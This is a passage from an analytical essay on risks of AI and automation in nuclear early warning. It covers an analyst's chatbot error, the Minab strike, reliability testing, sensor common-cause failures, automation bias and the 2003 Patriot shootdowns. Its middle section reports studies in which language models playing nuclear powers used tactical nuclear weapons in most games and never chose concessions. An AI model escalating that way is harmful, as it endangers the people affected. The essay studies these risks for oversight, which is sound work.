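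If CNN's account is right, the analyst's second use of AI is more worrying for nuclear warning than the first. A colleague might have questioned the chatbot's mistaken answer, but once it was in the format of a standard report, readers had little reason to treat it differently from intelligence that people had checked. Officers in a missile conference would have the same difficulty telling the two apart, and far less time to do it.

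### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the public account relies on what officials told Bloomberg and other news organisations.

The reported cause was outdated target data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. It also reports that an American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database that planners used to choose targets. Later reviews of the building did not correct the database.

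Military planners used AI through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Officials said some Central Command staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The officials also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and the pace of a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

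Agahi used Minab to illustrate the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The reported error was an old label in a database, and nobody has reported that a language model wrote it. But a language model summarising that database would probably have repeated the label, because the correction was in another system. An outdated record of an adversary's missile bases could enter a nuclear assessment in the same way.

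### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

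At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Players reached full strategic nuclear war three times, but only once by choice. In the other two cases, a random "accident" built into the game raised GPT-5.2's chosen action to the highest level. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The rules help to explain these results. On each turn, the player with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a concession would usually have cost territory. A lead of five points won the game. The models also received leader profiles and scenarios that emphasised credibility, prestige and opportunities that might not return. The 95 per cent figure therefore describes these models in this game and is not an estimate of the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

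The effect of deadlines is more relevant to launch on warning. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games where the players knew that the result would become final on a certain turn.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games with tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Median of highest escalation level (maximum 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

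Payne acknowledged that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The result is still a good reason not to trust a test that gives a model unlimited time when its users will have minutes.

An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), gave less dramatic results with models that are now obsolete. It simulated eight nations over 14 days, all controlled by the same model, and ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of all actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Rivera and colleagues were more concerned about sudden jumps in escalation that they could not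 predict, and they called the work a proof of concept.

### Does a simulated president tell us anything about a summary?

A sceptic could object that a model playing a head of state shows little about a model that summarises reports for one, because summarising is a different role with no territory to win.

The best evidence for this objection is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models to recommend a course of action instead of playing a leader. Two specialists in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, which produced about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Payne's, which count a whole game of about 16 turns if it included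 one nuclear strike. But they suggest that a model's role and the rules of the exercise make a large difference.

The same study also gives reasons for concern about advisers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Three of the eight models made more nuclear recommendations, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. A false statement in an intelligence summary could have a similar effect if a second model used the summary to draft options.

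Payne's games also provide some evidence about assessment, because the models had to predict each other's moves. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, by an average of 43 points on the 1,000-point scale, while Gemini overestimated it by 55 points. If analysts' software showed similar biases, a leader's view of an adversary would depend partly on which model the government had bought.

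The objection is therefore mostly right about the headline figures, because none of the three studies measured how often a summary would be wrong. A direct test would give a model a file of reports containing a planted error and several caveats, then check which of them appeared in the summary. The simulations do show that changes in role, wording and time limits can change a model's output, so a government would have to test the exact system it planned to use.

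### Sources, uncertainty and a separate channel

Someone who checked the original intelligence on the ship's manifest could have caught the chatbot's error. Software can make this easier by linking each statement in a summary to its source and date, and the Defense Innovation Unit's request for threat-analysis software already asks for a record of where data came from. But a link can only lead to what is in the database, which at Minab was an outdated record. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which could help if they can also access the systems where analysts record corrections. According to Hindustan Times, officials said there was no single standard for checking AI-produced information, and setting one requires no new technology.

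A summary should also preserve the uncertainty stated in its sources, and an editor can check that it does. A confidence figure written by the language model is less useful, because it is also generated text. Developers could run the same query several times and show readers where the answers differ, but this would not reveal mistakes that the model makes every time. In Jensen and colleagues' study, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

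A rule that only sensor data can confirm an attack would protect leaders better during an alarm. Generated text could still inform the daily assessment of an adversary, but it could not count as one of the two sources needed for high confidence. The rule would also prevent circular confirmation, in which a summary draws on a sensor alarm and then appears to support it. Designers would have to enforce the rule deliberately, because the kind of software the Defense Innovation Unit wants would merge radar data and classified reports into a single account. Confirmation would be somewhat slower when the intelligence was right, but that seems acceptable, since a large missile attack should also appear on the sensors.

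No rule can remove a belief that a leader already holds. A president who read that morning that an adversary was dispersing its missiles will remember it when the alarm comes. But strategic warning usually builds up over days or weeks, so analysts can check most of it before any alarm. They can't do this for a report that arrives during an alarm. Officials had time to discover the error about the Chinese ship because a boarding takes a while to prepare, and aircraft were reportedly already in the air when they found it. A president with eight minutes or less can't wait for an analyst to recheck the source. Commanders could agree in advance to keep unchecked reports out of the conference, but they would then sometimes withhold a true report.

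## Can testing or independent sensors show that the system is safe?

A government's main reasons to trust its warning system are that the system has passed its tests and that it follows dual phenomenology, the rule that satellites and radar must both report an attack. Testing and separate sensors reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, but neither can show that the risk is low enough, because the worst failures are too rare to appear in any practical test and separate sensors can share faults that nobody has noticed.

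### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose that a "failure" is a false alarm convincing enough to pass every check before it reaches the leader, and that the government wants fewer than one in 1,000 years. If failures happen at random at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is *e*^(−*λT*). This chance is about 5 per cent when *λ* is 3/*T*, so engineers who see no failures in *T* years can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*T*.

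Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule also explains why, after 37 years without an inadvertent war, Barrett and colleagues could reject only a yearly risk above about 8 per cent (3/37). To show that a warning system fails less than once in 1,000 years, engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a failure.

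Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayes' rule to work out what years without a failure imply about the future. An observer who starts with no opinion about the software, and sees it run for *t* years without a failure, should expect only an even chance of another *t* years without one. More generally, the chance of a further *s* years without a failure is *t*/(*t* + *s*).

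| Years without a failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of another 1,000 years without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | More than once in 3 years | 1% |
| 30 | More than once in 10 years | 3% |
| 300 | More than once in 100 years | 23% |
| 3,000 | More than once in 1,000 years | 75% |

An observer who had good reason to trust the software before testing could be more confident, but nearly all of that confidence would come from the earlier opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but the engineers can test it for only a thousand. They can accept the software only if they believed before testing that it had roughly that chance.

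Engineers can test ordinary products faster by running many copies at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long this would take for flight-control software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years to produce one failure. The target for the warning system is about a thousand times less strict per hour, but a country has only one set of satellites and radars. Ten copies of the software processing the same sensor data would encounter the same events, so running them for ten years would provide much weaker evidence than 100 years of operation.

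### Fixing faults does not shorten the test much

Real software fails in testing, and engineers fix the faults they find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the failures of a military-style command and control system during this process. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures less than quadrupled. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

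A fix can also introduce a new fault. Strictly, the clean record restarts after every change, so a warning system updated every year never accumulates more than a year of evidence about its current version. Engineers can reasonably carry over some confidence from the previous version if the change is small and they understand its effects. They have less reason to do so after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change its outputs for inputs unrelated to the new data.

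The quality of the record matters as well as its length. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should continue or brake. It can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log records that the monitor failed but not which error it made, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A warning system can likewise report an attack that isn't happening or miss a real one, and these errors have very different consequences.

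### Replays, simulations and proofs

A missed attack is easier to test for than a false alarm. It is a failure on demand, meaning it can happen only when there is an attack to detect, so engineers measure the failure rate per attack instead of per year. If the system detected all of 3,000 simulated attacks, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it would miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks. A fast computer could run that test in days, but the result would hold only for attacks like the simulated ones.

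False alarms can arise at any moment, so a test for them needs long stretches of ordinary sensor data. Engineers could replay 50 years of satellite recordings at 100 times normal speed and finish in six months. This would be a useful test of new software, but replaying the same recordings 60 times would not provide 3,000 years of evidence. The recordings cover only 50 years of sunlight, meteors and rocket launches, so they probably don't include an event that happens once in 500 years.

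In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. But they argued that engineers now had to trust the equipment that generated the test cases and the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each answer is right. If the oracle and the warning software rely on the same mistaken description of an attack, the software will pass the test.

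Formal proof avoids the need for long tests. Engineers write down exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically, usually with other software, that the design always does it. They could prove, for example, that test data never reach a live display, which would have prevented the alarm of November 1979, or that the computer never reports a confirmed attack unless both the satellite and the radar channels have reported one. Such a proof covers every possible input, including those that no test would produce.

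A mathematical proof of safety can contain errors, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. More fundamentally, a proof applies only to a written description of the system and its surroundings. Engineers can define precisely what "both channels have reported an attack" means inside a computer, but they can't define as precisely which heat sources are attacks, so they have no complete statement to prove. In *Design for Validation*, the NASA researchers Johnson and Butler argued that proof is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it.

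### Doesn't this prove too much?

The same argument seems to count against airliners, which are very safe even though nobody tested their software for a million years. Aviation authorities dealt with the problem by leaving software errors out of the numerical requirement and asking manufacturers to follow good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this inconsistent, because the authorities required a very low failure rate and then accepted other evidence that was insufficient to show it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

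Airliners show that engineers can build extremely reliable software. But the evidence came only after the software entered service, from thousands of aircraft that together fly millions of hours a year, and a fault that causes one crash can be fixed in the rest of the fleet. Evidence for the reliability of telephone switches also came from use, across many installations. Those in the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A warning system might be just as reliable, but nobody would know that in advance, and its operators can't rely on learning from the first serious failure, because it could start a nuclear war.

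Experts' confidence is a poor substitute for such a record. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that expensive analyses are often wrong when they conclude that accidents are improbable enough to permit operation, and that these errors can happen without dishonesty.

### Two sensors that must agree

Dual phenomenology appears to offer a way around the 3,000 years. A false alarm would require two sensors to be wrong at the same time, so neither would need to be very reliable.

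Suppose an infrared satellite system and a radar network each produce one serious false report a year, at random times, and officers treat two reports as agreeing if they come within ten minutes of each other. A false radar report would match a false satellite report if it came up to ten minutes before or after it, a window of 20 minutes. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the two errors will coincide about once in 526,000/20, or 26,000, years. That is far better than the target, and engineers can easily check the figure of one error a year for each sensor.

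The calculation is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent. Some errors may have a common cause, meaning that a single fault makes both sensors, or the equipment behind them, wrong at once. If 1 per cent of each sensor's errors have a common cause, those errors produce a joint false report about once in 100 years, and chance coincidences add little to that rate.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Average time between joint false reports |
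|---|---|
| None | 26,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,200 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 960 years |
| 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 1 in 10 | 10 years |

To keep joint false reports below one in 1,000 years, the share of errors with a common cause must stay slightly below 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 errors without finding a shared one to be confident of this. At one error a year, that would take about 3,000 years, and the second sensor was supposed to make such a long test unnecessary.

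Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about backup software. In their example, each version of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. The engineers assume that the versions fail independently, and they would most likely never see a joint failure in 100 years of testing. They would therefore estimate a failure rate for the system more than 300 times lower than the true one.

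Engineers could get more data by counting minor errors, such as stray tracks, which occur by the thousand every month. If stray infrared and radar tracks coincided more often than chance would allow, they would have a common cause. This check takes little effort and is well worth making. Engineers would learn less from finding no excess of coincidences, because the rare errors that get through screening may have different causes from the common ones that screening catches.

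John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of the same program on a million test cases each. The versions were reliable, averaging seven failures per 10,000 cases, but they failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict. Other researchers confirmed the result. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail, even when the programmers work separately.

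A satellite and a radar are less likely than two versions of a program to fail in the same situation, because they rely on different physics. Sunlit clouds can trigger a false alarm from the infrared satellite alone, and the rising moon can trigger one from the radar alone. But using both sensors doesn't rule out a false alarm from a harmless rocket, because both may correctly detect it.

### How separate sensors come to share a fault

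Sensors that rely on different physics are independent only until their data are combined. The chip that failed in 1980 was downstream of that point. Modern systems can create several other dependencies between the sensors.

The simplest way for two sensors to fail together is through shared software. If the ground systems for both use the same program to turn detections into tracks, an error in it can produce a false track from either sensor, and possibly from both during the same unusual event. Shared training data can have the same effect even when the code is different. For example, an infrared classifier and a radar classifier might both be trained on attacks generated by the same simulator. If the simulator's designers underestimated how much a regional missile salvo resembles the start of an attack on the United States, both classifiers will make the same mistake and seem to confirm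 each other.

A program that merges the sensors' feeds links them most closely. Such a program often uses one sensor to direct another. For example, when the satellites report a launch, it can make the radar software search that part of the sky more closely and accept a fainter echo. This helps the radar detect real missiles sooner, but also makes it more likely to report one that isn't there.

Some invented figures illustrate how much a lower threshold weakens the radar's confirmation. Suppose that the radar, working alone, reports an object in 95 per cent of real attacks and in 0.1 per cent of satellite false alarms. Its report then multiplies the odds of an attack by 950. With the lower threshold, it reports an object in 98 per cent of real attacks and in 5 per cent of satellite false alarms. Its report then multiplies the odds by only about 20, though the screen would show "confirmed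 by radar" in both cases.

Merging reports also hides disagreement between them. In June 1980, crews doubted the alarm partly because displays at different command posts showed different attacks. A program that resolved such conflicts and sent everyone the same account with a single confidence score would remove that clue. The Defense Innovation Unit's request for continuously updated, combined accounts of missile threats suggests interest in a program like this.

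Merging data is still useful because a target too faint for either sensor alone may be visible in their combined data, and a single track is easier to follow than several fragments. States can keep most of this benefit if they use the merged track to follow missiles and plan defences, but confirm an attack from each sensor's own report. Separate software would process each report, using a fixed threshold that the other sensor can't change. States would have to maintain a second set of software, and some attacks that the merged system detects first would remain unconfirmed for longer.

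### Intruders

Cyber intrusion is a common cause of failure that doesn't occur at random. The figure of 26,000 years assumes that each sensor's errors occur at unrelated times, but an intruder with access to both channels could choose when the errors occur, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. Testing can't give a rate for this, however long it runs, because a year without intrusions is little evidence of what an adversary plans for the next.

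Shared suppliers, updates and networks spread deliberate faults as well as accidental ones. An intrusion might produce a false alarm or conceal a real attack. Even discovering an intrusion could lead officers to distrust a correct warning or to interpret the intrusion as preparation for an attack.

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argued that defenders concentrate too much on keeping intruders out, which they regularly fail to do. She wanted designers to assume that an enemy will get in and to make sure no harm can follow. This applies whether a false message comes from an enemy, a broken chip or an operator's slip. She also noted that physical isolation from other networks is one of the few basic techniques with a good record. Isolation is hard to combine with a plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services.

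### Do complex systems have to fail?

If nobody can prove that a system is safe, its safety depends heavily on the organisation that runs it, and scholars have long disagreed about how much an organisation can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are rare but normal in systems with two properties. Their parts interact in complex ways, so small failures can combine in a form that no designer foresaw and no operator understands at the time. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices to such systems may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

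The optimistic view came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly, checks overlapped, and junior staff could stop an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested this view and Perrow's against the history of US nuclear forces and found more support for Perrow's. He documented repeated failures of supposedly independent safeguards, and organisations that learned little from their mistakes because they had reasons to play them down.

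The best evidence for optimism is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy created it after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. It covers only the parts that keep water out of the hull or bring the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. For these parts, the Navy requires documentary evidence of every material, weld and test, and certifiers who don't answer to the construction managers can refuse to let a submarine dive. The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one at sea, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

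Other improvements in submarine design probably account for part of the change, but the record is impressive and long enough to count as statistical evidence. A fleet of about 70 submarines accumulates 3,000 years of operation in 43 years. Operators of a warning system could copy every SUBSAFE procedure and still lack this evidence.

SUBSAFE also deals with a hazard that engineers understand. They know how seawater reaches a compartment and what a sound weld looks like, so inspectors know what to look for. SUBSAFE is a weaker guide to the faults Perrow had in mind, which are unforeseen interactions between working parts. But his theory is hard to test, because it predicts an eventual accident without giving a date, and almost any safety record is consistent with that.

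The two views conflict less than the dispute suggests. SUBSAFE works partly because the Navy limited the program to a small set of critical parts and kept them simple and well documented, which reduces the complexity that worried Perrow. Warning officials could do the same for the equipment that carries an alarm from the sensors to the leader. They could do much less about tight coupling, because the missiles' flight time and the decision to launch before impact determine how much time there is to respond.

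### Leveson's case for less technology

Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks most safety analysis is wrong to focus on parts that break, because a complex system can cause an accident even when every part meets its specification. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. Making the legs or software more reliable would not have prevented the shutdown.

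Leveson developed a method called STPA to find such cases. Analysts list the commands that would be dangerous in the wrong circumstances, then work backwards to find how each could be given. The Missile Defense Agency used it on the US missile defence system shortly before deployment. The radars, interceptors and command systems each had a safety programme, but combining them had created risks that older methods could not analyse. Leveson illustrates the kind of problem STPA found with a fictional version of the system. In one case, which resembles NORAD's 1979 alarm, test commands could reach a live launcher even though no component had failed. This could happen in the short interval before the computer received the update that the launcher was no longer connected to a simulator.

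She advises using less technology in nuclear command. She credits the safety record of nuclear weapons to conservative engineering, such as simple mechanical devices that prevent accidental detonation. She wants designers to remove unnecessary functions, write complete specifications before they program, and use software only where simpler hardware won't do. In her view, these standards mean that "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited". She considers management just as important. The Space Shuttle had some of the most carefully written software of its time, but NASA still lost two shuttles, and managers' decisions played an important part.

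Parts of this argument are weaker than others. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that conservative engineering works, for the same reason that it is weak evidence of low risk. Leveson is also recommending a method she invented, STPA, which can find dangerous interactions but can't show that none remain or estimate how likely they are. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if the task itself is complicated, a version built without software may be just as hard to check, and that the real gain from avoiding software comes from being forced to make the system do less.

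A simple warning system might miss new weapons or produce more false alarms than a complex one. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that military buyers often accept less safety from accidents in return for sophisticated technology that protects them from an enemy. Leveson doubted that the Pentagon would strip away complexity, and conceded that keeping software out of critical functions would no longer be possible. Her case for simplicity is strongest for the last stages of the chain, where there are few messages and the task is simple.

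### Fail-safe reviews

A government can also commission fail-safe reviews, which are periodic, independent examinations of its nuclear forces and related systems to find weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Congress required one in 2022 at the urging of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks. According to the European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, the law told the defence secretary to charter an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and related systems. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the reviewers finished in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing on the results.

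On 17 September 2026 NTI called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct a new generation of fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argued that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. AI may undermine all three assumptions. She also thought the debate about keeping a human in the loop was too narrow, because AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. She argued that governments first need to find out where they are using it.

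Reviewers who trace every supplier, software library, training set and network link behind the satellites and radars can find a common cause of failure that a century of testing would probably miss. They need access to both channels, since a team that examines only one won't see what the two have in common.

Reviews are also practical to carry out. The European Leadership Network and its partners stressed in the *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) that a state can strengthen its own safeguards without negotiations, a treaty or verification. But other states cannot tell how thorough a review was or whether the government acted on it. Promoters of these reviews have held workshops with participants from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. The list does not include Russia, which has the only other large force that may launch on warning.

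### What engineers can do without proof

Engineers can still make the system considerably safer. They can keep the path from sensor to leader short and simple enough to analyse, and prove some of its properties. They can process satellite and radar data with different software, from different suppliers and trained on different data, and show officers both results before merging them. They can also restrict what learned software may do. For example, it could be allowed to rank tracks for an operator, but not to delete tracks, call a conference or count as one of the two confirming sources. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends research into such low-risk uses of AI and into fail-safe protocols for them.

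Letting software rank tracks but not confirm an attack by itself is more valuable than another year of testing, because it limits the damage from faults that nobody has found. A ranking mistake may still cause a busy operator to look at a track too late.

None of this would demonstrate a rate below one failure in 1,000 years. British nuclear power regulators faced the same difficulty and chose not to rely on such a demonstration. Guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. If a plant needs greater reliability, its designers must add a separate safety mechanism.

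Independent sensors work for reactors partly because a reactor has a safe state. When the instruments disagree, the protection system can shut the reactor down, and an unnecessary shutdown costs only money. A warning system has a comparable safe state only if its government can safely wait when the sensors disagree. If the government expects to lose its silo missiles by waiting, engineers can't make waiting safe, however well they design the sensors.

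## Why do operators accept a wrong machine judgement or reject a right one?

Engineers can't show that a warning system is safe, so a state also relies on its duty crews to notice when the system is wrong. American crews recognised false alarms in 1979 and 1980, as Petrov did in 1983. But people often stop checking a machine that is usually reliable, and after enough false alarms they may dismiss its warnings.

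Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a false machine report, for example when an officer reports a false alarm as a real attack. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, such as when an operator overlooks a launch that the software ranked as harmless.

### Experiments with an imperfect aid

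*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who did the same work without one. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, following a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

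| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83 | 72 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89 | 84 |

Students with the aid scored better overall than those without it, but they missed more than 13 times as many of the events it failed to announce. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted each one. The better average would justify the aid in many jobs, but in nuclear warning a single accepted error could outweigh any number of correct answers.

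The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82 per cent when its announcements and instructions were 94 per cent reliable. They still relied on it, and those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors.

Skitka then asked whether people notice contradictory evidence and discount it, or never look at it. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. When told how reliable each source was, the students generally chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to check other evidence. If she is right, designers may be able to reduce these errors by putting the contradictory evidence in front of the operator. But the students were answering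 a questionnaire, with no other work competing for their attention.

In a 2010 review in *Human Factors*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks demand their attention. They also found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it.

### Nine thousand people and an obscured aircraft

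Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how often people change their answers on a military task after receiving advice. They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of these rounds.

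People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn inferred that beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

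The curve is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It shows how often people changed their answers after good and bad advice combined, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean they were biased. Few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argued that military personnel would not do this task differently, but they didn't test any.

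### Distrust after false alarms

Frequent false alarms can cause the opposite error, in which operators ignore the system even when it is right. Harold Brown worried about this after the alarms of June 1980. If 99 out of 100 alarms are false, an operator who ignores every alarm will be right 99 per cent of the time, with much less work. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people trusted a system less after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable.

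Frequent false alarms don't always make operators distrust a warning system. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of a possible collision. Although 45 per cent of the alerts were false, the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more of the true ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on their own displays, and they often acted before the alert sounded. A missile-warning officer has much less independent information about an attack, so this result may not apply to missile warning.

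### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

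The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists several contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have, so a descending aircraft could match them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
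- The battery had not loaded the codes for another type of challenge that all coalition aircraft could answer.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on how to recognise false alarms.

The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

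The crew's electronic challenge was a poor check on the computer because it largely repeated one of the computer's own tests. The computer already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

On 2 April, US Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq as it flew back to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to US Central Command's conclusions, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain why the operators mistook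 an aircraft for a missile. But both batteries used the same type of equipment, so a common cause could have misled them, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In the Iraq war, however, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, probably all successfully, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The system shot down two of those aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 missions. Because real attacks were so rare, as in nuclear warning, even this low error rate meant that mistakes made up a large share of the system's engagements.

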